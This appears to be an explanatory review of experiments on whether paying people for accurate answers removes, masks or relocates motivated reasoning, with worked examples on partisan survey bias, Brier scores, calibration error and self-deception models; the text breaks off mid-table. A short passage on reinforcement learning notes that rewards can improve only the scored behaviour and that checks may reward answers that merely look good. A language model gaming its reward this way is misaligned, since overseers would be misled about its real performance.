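# Whether paying for accuracy removes motivated reasoning or relocates it

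## Motivated reasoning, calibration and payment for accuracy

Motivated reasoning means forming or defending a belief partly because one wants it to be true. Psychologists have argued about it for decades, and economists and political scientists now test for it by paying people for correct answers and seeing whether the bias goes away. Sports fans are convenient subjects because they care who wins and the result soon shows who was right. Simmons and Massey (2012), in *Is Optimism Real?*, asked American football fans to predict the winner of a coming game and promised them a gift certificate of either $5 or $50 for a correct forecast. A fan of the weaker team who wants the certificate should pick the opponent.

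If the fan picks his own team anyway, he may believe in it, or he may be showing loyalty. If the $50 makes him pick the opponent, he may have thought harder about the game, or he may have stopped showing loyalty because it could now lose him $50. He may also make up for the unwelcome forecast with another belief, such as that the referees are against his team. Money for accuracy could therefore remove a bias, hide it, leave it alone or move it. Developers who train language models with rewards face a related question, because a reward can improve the behavior being scored without improving anything else.

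### What counts as motivated reasoning

Much of the later work builds on *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, a review in which the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) distinguished accuracy goals from directional goals. Someone with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, while someone with a directional goal wants to reach a particular answer, which biases their reasoning.

On Kunda's account, people with a directional goal look for a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and they give up the conclusion they want if they cannot find support for it. Their wish biases the search without their noticing, so that some memories and rules of inference come to mind and others do not. Klein and Kunda had participants watch a man get a perfect score in a history quiz. Those who expected him to be their partner in a later game rated him better at history than those who expected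 to play against him did. Even the future opponents rated him above average. But they gave more weight to luck than the future partners did and thought the average student better at the task, and both beliefs made his perfect score less impressive.

Ignorance, honest error and lying can each produce the same wrong answer as motivated reasoning. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) gives examples of mistakes that don't require a wish. People may underestimate their risk of a disease because nobody has told them what causes it, and roulette players may think a number is due because they misunderstand chance. The paper is about wishful thinking, the kind of motivated reasoning that makes a good outcome seem likelier, or a bad one less likely, than the evidence warrants. Liars give an answer they know is worse, whereas motivated reasoners at least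 partly believe theirs.

A correlation between wishes and forecasts does not establish wishful thinking. Before the American presidential election of 1932, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters expected Roosevelt to win, compared with 73% of Hoover's supporters. Krizan and Windschitl point out that the same information may have shaped both the preference and the forecast, or that voters may have warmed to the candidate they expected to win. To rule out these explanations, the experimenter has to assign the wish, and even that may not be enough. In *Predicting World Cup Results*, participants who stood to earn money if a randomly chosen team won gave that team a higher probability of winning. But participants also raised a team's chances when the researchers drew attention to it without offering money.

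*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) uses a design that leaves less room for other explanations. Participants identified patterns on a screen, and one type of pattern could bring an electric shock or a loss of money. The researchers measured wishful thinking as accuracy on safe patterns minus accuracy on threatening ones. They kept changing which pattern carried the threat, so the difference cannot come from one pattern being easier to see. Extra attention to the threatening pattern should, if anything, have made participants report it more often, but they reported it less.

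Payment strengthens the accuracy goal, but this probably helps only sometimes. Kunda found good evidence that people who want to be accurate think more carefully and show less of several biases, provided they know a better way of reasoning, regard it as better and can use it. In one study that Kunda reviews, people told to be objective still judged unwelcome research more harshly, but asking people what they would have thought of the same study with the opposite result prevented this. Kunda also suspected that an accuracy goal might make a directional bias worse, since a person who thinks harder can build a better case for the conclusion he wants, but nobody had seriously tested this by 1990.

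Payment may also affect forecasts differently from other judgements. People usually know that events will show whether a forecast was right, whereas the result of a match won't settle whether the referee was fair. Krizan and Windschitl argue that this knowledge already restrains wishful thinking in forecasts, even without payment.

### Held and stated belief

A held belief is what a person treats as likely, and a stated belief is what the person reports. Suppose a fan thinks his team has a 40% chance of winning. If a correct pick wins $50, picking his team is worth $20 on average and picking the opponent is worth $30, so picking his team costs him $10 on average. If a correct pick wins $5, it costs him $1. If he is willing to give up $3 to support his team, he will pick it for the $5 prize but not for the $50 prize, though his held belief is 40% in both cases. His pick for the $5 prize is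 an example of expressive answering, which means supporting one's side by giving an answer one does not believe.

Researchers cannot observe beliefs directly, so they look for further evidence that a stated belief is sincere. Simmons and Massey counted people as true believers only if they gave their chosen team more than a 50% chance, expected to be more surprised by its defeat than by its victory, rated their motivation to be accurate at the top of the scale, and reported that they genuinely believed the forecast. Optimism persisted in this group too. But all four answers were unpaid, and a stubborn loyalist could give them without believing them. Evidence is stronger when people have less control over it. Kunda makes this point about reaction times, which are harder to control than a list of memories a person chooses to report.

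### Four possible results of payment

The cleanest experiment randomly pays some people for accuracy and not others. It then compares the two groups' answers to the question that payment covers, some indicator of what they believe about it, and their judgements on a related question for which neither group is paid.

| Result | Answer to the paid question | Held belief on that question | Related unpaid judgement |
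|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | improves | improves | gets no worse |
| Masking | improves | stays biased | stays as it was |
| Persistence | does not improve | stays biased | stays as it was |
| Relocation | improves | may or may not improve | gets worse |

Removing a bias and masking it can produce the same answers to the paid question. To tell them apart, a researcher needs a measure that the payment does not cover, such as a later choice with its own consequences. If fans who picked the opponent for $50 then plan their week around their team's victory, the payment has masked the bias. The timing of the offer also helps distinguish the two. Kunda reports that accuracy instructions reduced bias when people received them before seeing the evidence, but had no effect when they received them afterwards. If an offer made after people have studied the evidence changes their answers as much as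 an earlier offer would, it has more likely changed what they are willing to report than how they interpreted the evidence.

Persistence means that paid and unpaid groups are equally biased. A researcher who finds it has to show that participants understood the offer and that the sample was large enough to detect a change. Even then, a larger sum might have reduced the bias. In *Hope Over Experience*, football fans stayed optimistic through a whole season despite payment and regular feedback. The result can also depend on the task. Engelmann and colleagues found persistence in three experiments, with some bonuses 200 times as large as others, but found a reduction in a fourth, where participants could improve their answers by looking for longer.

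Relocation is the hardest of the four to establish. Suppose fans earn money for forecasting the winner and nothing for judging the referee. If their forecasts improve and they still think the referee unfair, this does not show relocation, because they might have thought so without the payment. The researcher has to compare them with fans who earn nothing for either judgement. Payment for the forecast has made the other judgement worse only if the paid fans are harsher on the referee than the unpaid ones. If the two groups are equally harsh, the bias against the referee has merely persisted.

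### Calibration and the Brier score

Someone's pick of a winner reveals little about how confident they are. A fan who puts his team's chances at 90% when the evidence supports 70% makes the same pick as an unbiased forecaster and earns the same prize. Detecting the bias requires asking for probabilities and comparing many of them with the outcomes.

Calibration is the match between how confident people say they are and how often they are right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard illustration, in which 80 of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Suppose a fan makes 100 forecasts that the home team will win, using only three levels of confidence.

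| Stated chance of a home win | Forecasts | Home wins | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 20 points |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 10 points |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 50% | 0 points |

The fan is well calibrated at 50% and overconfident above it. Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes such a table as the average gap, weighted by each group's share of the forecasts. Here it is 0.2 × 20 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 7 percentage points. For a system that can state any number, researchers first sort the forecasts into bins, such as 80% to 90%.

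ECE is useful for describing forecasts but a poor basis for paying for them. The home team won 57 of the 100 games, so a forecaster who said 57% every time would have an ECE of zero without identifying which games the home team was more likely to win. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which the true chances of many events lie anywhere between one third and two thirds. Someone who always says 50% gets an ECE close to zero. An expert who knows and reports each true chance will almost never use the same number twice, so each forecast forms its own group. The observed frequency in each group is then either 0 or 1, which gives the expert an ECE of at least one third. Wider bins reduce the expert's disadvantage but don't give the expert an advantage. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) adds that a forecaster who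 sees results along the way can reach an ECE of zero by misreporting the chances of later events to offset earlier misses.

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that scoring systems tempted weather forecasters to forecast something other than what they expected, and proposed a score that would not. The modern Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. Brier added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, which doubles the modern figure. In modern terms, the ten forecasts in his example scored about 0.095. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.21.

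The Brier score rewards honesty for a reason that takes only a little algebra. Let p be the true probability of the event and c the reported one. With probability p the event happens and the penalty is (1 − c)², and with probability 1 − p it does not happen and the penalty is c². The expected penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)².

The report has no influence on the first term on the right. The second term is never negative, and it is zero only when c = p, so the true probability is the best report. At p = 0.7 the expected penalties are:

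| Report c | Expected penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 |

A payment formula with this property is a proper scoring rule. Some sensible-looking penalties lack the property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between report and outcome instead of the squared difference, the expected penalty at p = 0.7 would be 0.42 for the honest report and 0.30 for a report of 100%. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that this penalty always pushes the forecaster to report 0% or 100%.

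The p in this argument can also stand for the forecaster's belief. A fan who sincerely puts his team's chances at 90% expects to do best by reporting 90%, even if the evidence supports 70%. A proper scoring rule thus gives him an immediate reason to report honestly, but it corrects his belief only if the prospect of a worse score makes him reconsider. That incentive may be weak. If a perfect forecast earns $10 and the payment falls in proportion to the Brier score, overstating the chance by 20 points costs him 40 cents on average.

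The Brier score depends on more than calibration. Someone who gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.25 on every toss. The fan in the table also scores 0.25 on average. His forecasts separated likelier home wins from less likely ones, but he would have scored slightly better, at 0.245, by saying 57% every time. If he had stated the observed frequencies of 70%, 60% and 50%, he would have scored 0.239.

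### Rewards in the training of language models

A language model writes an answer piece by piece, drawing each piece from probabilities that depend on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and an algorithm changes the parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. One widely used algorithm, according to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026), compares each answer with others that the model produced in the same batch. The reward works by altering the model, so the model does not need to understand it, whereas a fan promised $50 by an experimenter must understand the offer and act on it.

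Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) differ in where the reward comes from. In RLHF, people judge answers, and developers usually train a second model on those judgements to do the scoring. In RLVR, a program checks the answer, for example by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or by running code. A program is less likely to reward an answer that only looks good, at least if it checks what the developers actually want, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) cautions. Many tasks have no such check, so *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats the two methods as complementary. Even where a check exists, it may cover only part of what matters. A program that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one rewards a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer, so some newer methods add a Brier-type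 penalty based on the model's stated confidence.

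## Paying for correct answers to political questions

Most experiments on political beliefs pay a fixed sum for each correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. Researchers turned to such payments because Democrats and Republicans disagree in surveys about facts as well as policy. *You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) gives an example from the Reagan presidency. American unemployment fell from 7.1% in 1980 to 5.5% in 1988, yet only about 30% of strong Democrats said in 1988 that it had improved, compared with more than 80% of strong Republicans.

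The Democrats may have believed their answer, or they may have given it to make a Republican president look bad, which would be expressive answering. Some researchers find expressive answering reassuring because, as Malka and Adelman summarize the argument in *Expressive Survey Responding*, partisans who knowingly report false beliefs in a survey can still act on true ones elsewhere.

### The price of cheering

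Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, set out a model of a respondent who chooses between two answers, one of which flatters his party. Let p be the chance, as he sees it, that the partisan answer is right. He values three things: giving a true answer, earning the payment I for a correct one, and cheering for his party, which is worth c to him. The model measures I and c against the value of giving an answer he is certain is true, which it sets at 1. The two answers are then worth:

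- partisan answer: (1 + I)p + c
- other answer: (1 + I)(1 − p)

He gives the partisan answer when its value is at least as high, that is, when

c ≥ (1 + I)(1 − 2p).

The right-hand side is the least taste for cheering that will produce a partisan answer. It depends on the payment and on how sure he is:

| Believed chance that the partisan answer is right | No payment | I = 1 | I = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
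| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a Democrat sees a 30% chance (p = 0.3) that the Democratic answer is right, and his taste for cheering is 0.6. Without payment he gives the Democratic answer, because his taste exceeds the 0.4 needed to do so. With a payment of 1 he would need a taste of at least 0.8, so he switches to the answer he thinks is true. If he has no idea which answer is right, p is 0.5. Both answers are then equally likely to win the money, so he loses nothing by cheering, and no payment for correct answers will change his answer, however large. If p is above 0.5, he sincerely thinks the Democratic answer is more likely to be right, and payment gives him one more reason to choose it.

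A gap between the parties can therefore survive payment because people care strongly about cheering, because they sincerely disagree, or because they know they don't know the answer. To measure how much of the gap comes from the last reason, Bullock and colleagues added a smaller but certain payment for answering "don't know". In their worked example, I is 1 and "don't know" is worth 1.25 in money and honesty combined. For an unsure respondent who values cheering at only 0.1, the partisan answer is worth 1.1, so he answers "don't know".

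Payment never changes p in this model. It can only improve what people report. If a respondent knew the truth all along, the belief he held contained no bias to remove.

### Small payments and public facts

Bullock and colleagues ran their first experiment in October 2008. Participants had 20 seconds to answer each question, about topics such as casualties in Iraq and the economy under President Bush. In the paid group, each correct answer earned an entry in a draw for a $200 gift certificate. The researchers estimated that this made a correct answer worth about 17 cents. On a scale from 0 (the most Republican answer) to 1 (the most Democratic), the average gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers was 0.118 without payment and 0.053 with it, a 55% reduction. Participants do not seem to have looked up the answers, since payment did not help them with two obscure questions that the researchers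 included as a check.

In the second experiment, in 2012, participants earned between 10 cents and $1 for each correct answer. The gap fell by 60%, from 0.145 to 0.058. When participants could also earn a fifth to a third of that sum by choosing "don't know", the gap fell to 0.028, about 80% below the unpaid level. For the change in unemployment under Bush, these averages correspond to a gap of 0.9 percentage points without payment, 0.4 with payment for correct answers, and 0.2 with payment for "don't know" as well.

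Participants chose "don't know" for 48% of the questions when that answer paid. Even those who could earn only a fifth of the full payment that way, the average return from a blind guess, chose it 46% of the time, so they evidently had little confidence in any answer. But the 80% figure depends partly on how the researchers treated these responses. They gave every "don't know" to a question the same position on the scale, whichever party it came from, so each one automatically narrowed the gap. The figure shows how much partisan disagreement people will give up for a small certain sum, not that they knew the right answers.

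Prior and colleagues found that paying survey respondents $1 or $2 for each correct answer cut partisan bias by about half, with 11.5 percentage points of bias without payment and 6.1 with it. They measured bias as the share of errors that favored the respondent's party minus the share that did not. The data came from national surveys in 2004 and 2008 that asked about matters such as unemployment and the federal debt.

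In 2008 they gave another group no money, only a message that accurate answers were really important and that respondents would see their score afterward. Bias was 9.9 points in the control group, 3.8 in the paid group and 3.4 in the group that read the message. This fits the model if the message made respondents value honesty more, since that would discourage cheering just as payment does. But the message hardly increased the number of correct answers, because respondents made fewer errors in their own party's favor and more in the other party's.

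Money and the message worked only on people who knew a lot about politics. This also fits the model, because people who know little have no better answer to switch to. The effect was about half as large when the questions named President Bush, although that difference could be due to chance.

These results do not show that people were lying when nobody paid them. Prior and colleagues point out that a Democrat who doesn't know the unemployment rate may reason that it must be high because a Republican is president. Payment might make her think again, which would improve her belief as well as her answer. Graham, who ran a panel experiment on partisan views of the economy in April and May 2025, says in PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* that it is still not well understood why payment shrinks partisan bias. Payment could be reducing outright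 lying, or it could be reducing bias in how people reason from their impressions to an answer.

### New claims and news headlines

Unemployment figures are public, and many partisans have seen them. Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, suspected that payment would have less effect where people had no such knowledge. They wrote tweet-length summaries of 20 politically charged findings from academic journals, reversing the finding in half of them. Liberal and conservative Americans then judged which summaries were true.

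In the first of three studies, 350 participants received either a flat fee or the same fee plus 10 cents for each correct judgement and minus 10 cents for each wrong one. Participants on the flat fee accepted 68% of the true claims that suited their politics and 40% of the true claims that did not. Those paid for accuracy accepted 66% and 47%. Across true and false claims, paying for accuracy reduced the bias towards claims that suited participants' politics by 33.5%.

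A second study, with 402 participants, raised the stakes fifteenfold, to $1.50 gained or lost on each claim. The bias fell by only 21.6%, and the remaining bias cost participants an average of $7.20, or 57% of their bonus. This makes it hard to attribute the weak effect in the first study to its 10-cent payment. The two studies recruited people from different online platforms, so comparing them does not show that higher stakes work less well.

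Participants may have had no firm view and chosen the answer that suited their politics. To test this, Stein and colleagues gave 592 people a safe option in the third study: calling a claim false neither earned nor cost anything. Calling a claim true brought a gain if it was true and a loss if it was not, with one of three combinations of gain and loss. In the table, "confidence needed" is the level of confidence above which calling a claim true pays on average.

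| Condition | Gain if the claim is true | Loss if it is false | Confidence needed | Fall in bias, true claims | Fall in bias, false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging | $1.50 | $0.50 | 25% | 27% | 36% |
| Neutral | $1.50 | $1.50 | 50% | 37% | 25% |
| Discouraging | $0.50 | $1.50 | 75% | 39% | 44% |

Participants who were only guessing should have taken the safe option in the discouraging condition. Most of the bias remained even in that condition, and Stein and colleagues conclude that many participants were confident in their mistaken judgements. But the bias shrank most there, so some of the other participants had probably been guessing.

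Experiments with real news headlines gave a similar result. In *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023) showed people 16 headlines, half of them false, and offered up to $1 for judging them correctly. Across four experiments with 3,364 participants, payment reduced partisan bias by about 30%. Nearly all of the reduction came from participants accepting more true headlines that favored the other party. In the first experiment, they accepted 38% of these without payment and 52% with it. Payment did not make them more skeptical of false headlines, even those that favored their own party.

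The second experiment also tested a reward that pulled the other way. Some participants could earn up to $1 by identifying the headlines that members of their own party would like on social media. They then judged whether each headline was accurate, which earned them nothing. Others could earn money for both tasks. Rathje and colleagues scored accuracy as the number of true headlines accepted minus the number of false ones accepted:

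| Payment for | Accuracy score |
|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 3.01 |
| Accuracy and spotting what one's party would like | 2.42 |
| Nothing | 2.02 |
| Spotting what one's party would like | 1.78 |

The difference between the bottom two rows could be due to chance. But people offered both rewards did significantly worse than people offered only the accuracy reward, and not reliably better than people offered neither. Thinking about what their allies would like undid much of the benefit of paying for accuracy. Both groups that had to think about their party's tastes were also more willing to share news that favored their side, whether it was true or false.

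Participants in all four experiments also said whether they would share each headline, and nobody paid them for sharing accurate ones. If payment had moved the bias into sharing, the paid group's sharing should have become less accurate. When Rathje and colleagues pooled the data, the paid group's sharing was more accurate, although the effect was small and varied between experiments.

### Inflation forecasts around an election

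*When Talk Isn't Cheap* (Rholes and Wabitsch, 2026), a preliminary paper from February, reports Americans' forecasts of inflation over the coming year, which they could not look up. About 1,000 people took part in September 2024, under a Democratic president, and about 1,000 in March 2025, under a Republican one, with 517 taking part both times. Participants made a forecast, saw the Federal Reserve's projections, and then gave a second forecast as a set of probabilities.

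The researchers randomly assigned participants to be paid for the accuracy of their first forecast, their second, both or neither. A year later, those paid for accuracy could earn up to $10, depending on how close they came to actual inflation. The group paid for neither received a fixed $4 instead.

Without payment, supporters of the party out of power expected much higher inflation than supporters of the party in power, and the partisan gap reversed after the election. In March 2025, the average first forecast without payment was 14.9% among Democrats and −1.6% among Republicans. With payment, the averages were 6.3% and −0.6%.

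Rholes and Wabitsch compared all the forecasts, not only the averages, using the Wasserstein distance. This is the average difference between the two parties' forecasts at the same rank when each party's forecasts are ordered from lowest to highest. Payment reduced the distance by 75% in 2024 and 66% in 2025, or roughly 70% overall. Rholes and Wabitsch attribute most of the partisan gap to cheap talk, their term for answers that people do not believe and face no penalty for giving.

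Payment may have reduced partisanship less than this result suggests. Much of the gap between the parties came from extreme forecasts, and payment also discourages carelessness. In 2025 the gap between the parties' median forecasts narrowed by less than 40%, from 3.2 to 2.0 percentage points. Rholes and Wabitsch reply that payment had its largest effect on Republicans in 2024 and on Democrats in 2025, although the task was the same. Carelessness alone would not switch parties when the presidency did. But the party out of power also had the most extreme forecasts to begin with, so payment had more to correct there.

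About 30% of the gap remained. Rholes and Wabitsch trace part of it to people who were pessimistic about the economy. Among paid pessimists, supporters of the president's party gave the Federal Reserve's projections more weight than opponents did, but paid optimists showed no such difference. Rholes and Wabitsch take this as a sign that people sincerely hold some beliefs for partisan reasons. The evidence is correlational because the study did not assign participants to be pessimistic.

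### Why the estimates differ

| Study | What people judged | Payment for accuracy | Reduction in the partisan gap or bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullock and colleagues, 2008 | Public facts | About 17 cents per answer | 55% |
| Bullock and colleagues, 2012 | Public facts | 10 cents to $1 per answer | 60%, or 80% with "don't know" paid |
| Prior and colleagues | Economic facts | $1 or $2 per answer | 47% |
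| Rathje and colleagues | News headlines | Up to $1 in total | About 30% |
| Stein and colleagues, first study | Unfamiliar claims | 10 cents per claim | 33.5% |
| Stein and colleagues, second study | Unfamiliar claims | $1.50 per claim | 21.6% |
| Rholes and Wabitsch | Future inflation | Up to $10 in total | 66% to 75% |

The size of the payment does not explain the pattern, since some of the largest reductions came from payments of less than a dollar. Some of the variation comes from measurement. In their 2008 experiment, Bullock and colleagues analyzed only the questions on which unpaid Democrats and Republicans clearly disagreed. This tends to overstate the reduction, because some of those gaps will have been large by chance. Prior and colleagues kept all their questions. An inflation forecast can be any number, which leaves more room for exaggeration than a choice between true and false.

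Stein and colleagues stress familiarity. In the model's terms, a Democrat who has heard that unemployment fell under Reagan puts a low probability on the answer that it rose, and payment can persuade him to say it fell. But he can judge a new research finding only by his general beliefs about the world. These usually favor the claim that suits his politics, so payment gives him no reason to change his answer.

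This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The headlines that Rathje and colleagues used were already in circulation, yet bias fell no further for them than for new claims. Rholes and Wabitsch report that Peterson and Iyengar found a reduction of only a third on politicized topics such as climate change and gun sales. Nobody knew future inflation, but the reduction there was among the largest. The size of the reduction seems to depend on whether members of both parties can find the same better answer once they want one. People can make a reasonable guess about inflation from recent experience, and few who stop to think will settle on 15%. Testing this properly would require varying familiarity at random within one study, which none of these teams did.

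Bias that remains when people are paid for accuracy may not be motivated reasoning either. Liberals and conservatives read different news, and someone who reasons impartially from one-sided information will reach one-sided conclusions. Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski compared the two explanations in a 2026 study. They concluded that having the facts is only part of the matter, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*

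### Guessing what the graders think

People paid for correct answers are paid for matching an answer key. A conservative who thinks fact-checkers are biased can earn the bonus by predicting their verdict on a headline without changing his mind about whether the headline is true, in which case the payment would mask his bias.

Paid participants may have been guessing what social scientists think instead of reporting their own views. That would weaken the evidence that payment improves beliefs but strengthen the evidence that bias persists. Stein and colleagues note of their own results that such guessing should have made liberals' and conservatives' answers more similar than their actual views are, so the disagreement that remained would be a minimum estimate of how far their beliefs differ.

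Rathje and colleagues offer two replies. In their fourth experiment, some participants received no money but read that most people value accuracy and that sharing false news harms one's reputation. They accepted 44% of true headlines favoring the other party, compared with 35% in the control group and 49% in the paid group. Rathje and colleagues argue that these participants had no reason to misreport their beliefs because they had no bonus to earn. Second, few paid participants said afterwards that they had answered against their beliefs for the money.

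Neither reply settles the question. Members of the unpaid group also expected feedback on their accuracy, so they had some reason to anticipate the official verdict, and the group's overall partisan bias did not fall significantly. Participants who had misreported their beliefs for money might not admit it.

The answer key matters less in some designs. Rholes and Wabitsch paid for forecasts according to the inflation rate that later occurred, so participants had no existing answer to guess. Someone who distrusted official statistics would still have had to forecast the official number, though.

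Bullock and colleagues also found that payment weakened the link between people's factual answers and their planned votes. In the 2008 experiment, people who gave more Democratic answers were more likely to plan to vote for Obama. In the unpaid group, answers that were more Democratic by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between people, went with a 22 percentage point higher chance of planning to vote for him. In the paid group, the difference was only 13 points. They conclude that cheering makes factual beliefs look more closely tied to votes than they are. But the link would also weaken if paid participants were guessing the official answers while keeping their own beliefs.

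### Learning from opponents and from data

Payment may also affect whom people are willing to learn from. In *Sincere or motivated?*, Zhang and Rand (2023) had 3,206 Americans rate the accuracy of non-political headlines, then rate each one again after seeing a rating from a Democrat or a Republican. The rating they saw always matched the average verdict of professional fact-checkers, so participants did best by following it. Democrats followed it less when it came from a Republican, but Republicans showed no such difference.

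Zhang and Rand raised the maximum bonus for the second rating from one cent to $10, but Democrats discounted Republican advice as much as before. If they simply disliked agreeing with Republicans, the larger bonus should have changed their behavior. Democrats also thought their own party was better at the task, although the two parties did about equally well, and a $10 bonus for judging this correctly made no difference.

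Zhang and Rand infer that the belief was sincere. But the incentive to state it accurately was weaker than the $10 bonus suggests, because they paid according to a version of the Brier score, which deducts little for moderate exaggeration. Participants' willingness to change their minds is better evidence of sincerity. They moved about 19 points toward the other party when they learned that it had done better in 17 of 20 comparisons, and about 12 points toward their own party when it had done better. A sincere belief can still have a partisan origin, and Zhang and Rand acknowledge that their experiment does not show how the belief arose.

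Other researchers have studied how partisans read data, using a task from Kahan and colleagues. Participants see the results of an imaginary study of cities that did or did not ban carrying concealed guns:

| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | 223 cities | 75 cities |
| No ban | 107 cities | 21 cities |

The proportions in the table indicate that the ban reduced crime, since crime fell in 25% of the cities with a ban and 16% of those without one. Someone who looked only at the largest number could conclude that the ban increased crime. Other participants see the same numbers with the column headings swapped, which reverses the correct answer.

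Kahan and colleagues found that people read the table correctly more often when the result suited their politics, and that people who were good with numbers showed the larger bias. They called this motivated numeracy. In their explanation, people stop at the obvious reading if they like it. If they don't, they check the proportions, which only numerate people can do. Attempts to repeat the finding have had mixed results.

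A wrong answer on this task may mean that someone misread the table, or read it correctly and would not say so. The timing of the payment offer helps to distinguish these explanations. In *The effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19*, Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina (2022) announced a $1 payment before showing participants a similar table about mask mandates, so that the money could affect how carefully they read it. The bias on this topic was modest even among the 1,016 unpaid participants, whose accuracy rose by 4.4 to 4.8 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in how well the result suited their politics.

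In *Motivated Responding in Studies of Factual Learning*, Khanna and Sood (2017) offered to pay for correct answers only after participants had seen the gun table and could no longer go back to it, so the money could not change how they had read it. Payment still reduced the bias in their answers, although the effect depended on their initial position on the issue. Participants also remembered the numbers with little bias. Some of what had looked like biased learning was therefore reluctance to report an unwelcome result.

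Khanna and Sood also asked participants how convincing and well conducted the study was, and paid nobody for these answers. Participants generally rated a study higher when they liked its result, and this bias was larger in the group paid for reporting the result correctly. The researchers write that bias has a "whack-a-mole nature", and because they assigned payment at random, the difference between the groups is evidence that payment relocated the bias.

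The larger bias has two possible explanations. After admitting that the data contradicted them, participants may have looked harder for faults in the study and come to believe that it was poor. Or they may have kept the same view of the study and used the unpaid question to register a protest that would have cost them money in the paid one.

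## Paying for accuracy when the truth is unwelcome

People have a side to support on political questions, so they may give a biased answer only to show loyalty. Someone waiting for a medical test result has no side to support, but may still expect good news because bad news is frightening. Some economists argue that people deceive themselves less when being wrong would harm them more. If they are right, paying for accuracy should change what people believe as well as what they say, and a larger payment should have a larger effect.

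### Self-deception at a price

Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker published the best-known theory of this kind in 2005. They assume that people enjoy looking forward to good outcomes and suffer while they dread bad ones. A rosy belief therefore makes people happier now, but acting on it leaves them worse off later. An investor who overrates a share enjoys the prospect of getting rich but buys too much of it. In the theory, people hold whichever belief best balances the present pleasure against the later loss.

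Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole proposed a related theory in 2002, in which confidence also has a practical use. People who think highly of their own ability are less likely to give up on a difficult task, so they have a reason to ignore bad news about themselves. The drawback is that they sometimes attempt tasks that are beyond them.

The economist Bryan Caplan calls his version rational irrationality, and in the blog post *The Myth of the Rational Voter* he applies it to the experiments of Bullock and colleagues. The researchers thought payment worked largely by discouraging partisans from cheering for their own party. Caplan replies that partisans may sincerely believe their unpaid answers and think with more discipline once mistakes cost them money. He admits that the data fit both accounts. He adds that real elections resemble the unpaid condition, because a single vote is so unlikely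 to decide the result that a biased voter loses nothing by being wrong.

Engelmann and colleagues turned the idea of a price into a formula that they could test with their threatening patterns. Suppose a participant has to say whether a pattern tilts left or right, and one of the two tilts may bring an electric shock. After an honest look, she has some belief about which tilt she saw. She can then shift her belief by a distance d away from the threatening answer, with three consequences:

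- She feels less anxious. The benefit is σqZd, where Z is how bad the shock would be, q is the chance of a shock if the pattern is the threatening one, and σ is how strongly she feels anxiety about future harm.
- She can expect to win less money. If M is the prize for accuracy, the shift costs her ½Md² on average. The payment rule in the first experiment works like the Brier score in this respect.
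- She has to disregard her own evidence. This mental cost is λd², where λ is larger when the pattern is clearer.

Her net benefit is σqZd − (½M + λ)d². A small shift costs almost nothing, because d² is tiny when d is small, but the costs soon grow faster than the benefit. The best shift is the one at which a little more self-deception would add as much cost as relief:

σqZ = (M + 2λ)d, so d = σqZ/(M + 2λ).

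If the correct answer is the threatening one, her belief in it falls by d. If the correct answer is the safe one, her belief in it rises by d. Wishful thinking, W, is the difference between the two cases:

W = 2σqZ/(M + 2λ).

Suppose σqZ is 1 and λ is 10. Raising the prize from 1 to 20 should then cut wishful thinking, W, from 2/21 (about 9.5 percentage points) to 2/40 (5 percentage points).

The size of the predicted fall depends heavily on λ. If λ were 200, the same increase in the prize would reduce wishful thinking by less than 5%, because the mental burden would far outweigh the money. But for any λ, the formula predicts that wishful thinking rises in proportion to Z, so people should deceive themselves more when the threat is worse.

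### Shocks, losses and larger bonuses

Engelmann and colleagues ran five experiments with 1,714 participants. Wishful thinking is again measured as the percentage-point gap in accuracy between safe and threatening patterns.

| Experiment | Participants | Task | Threat | Accuracy bonus | Wishful thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Judge the tilt of a pattern shown for 0.15 seconds | Electric shock | €1 or €20 | 4 points |
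| 2 | 221 | Same as in experiment 1 | Loss of £0.10 or £5 | £0.10 or £8 | 17 points |
| 3 | 426 | Judge the overall tilt of eight patterns shown over four seconds | Loss of £1 | £0.05 or £10 | 4 points |
| 4 | 407 | Judge whether most of 100 dots are red or blue, within 40 seconds | Loss of £1 | £0.05 or £10 | 8 points |
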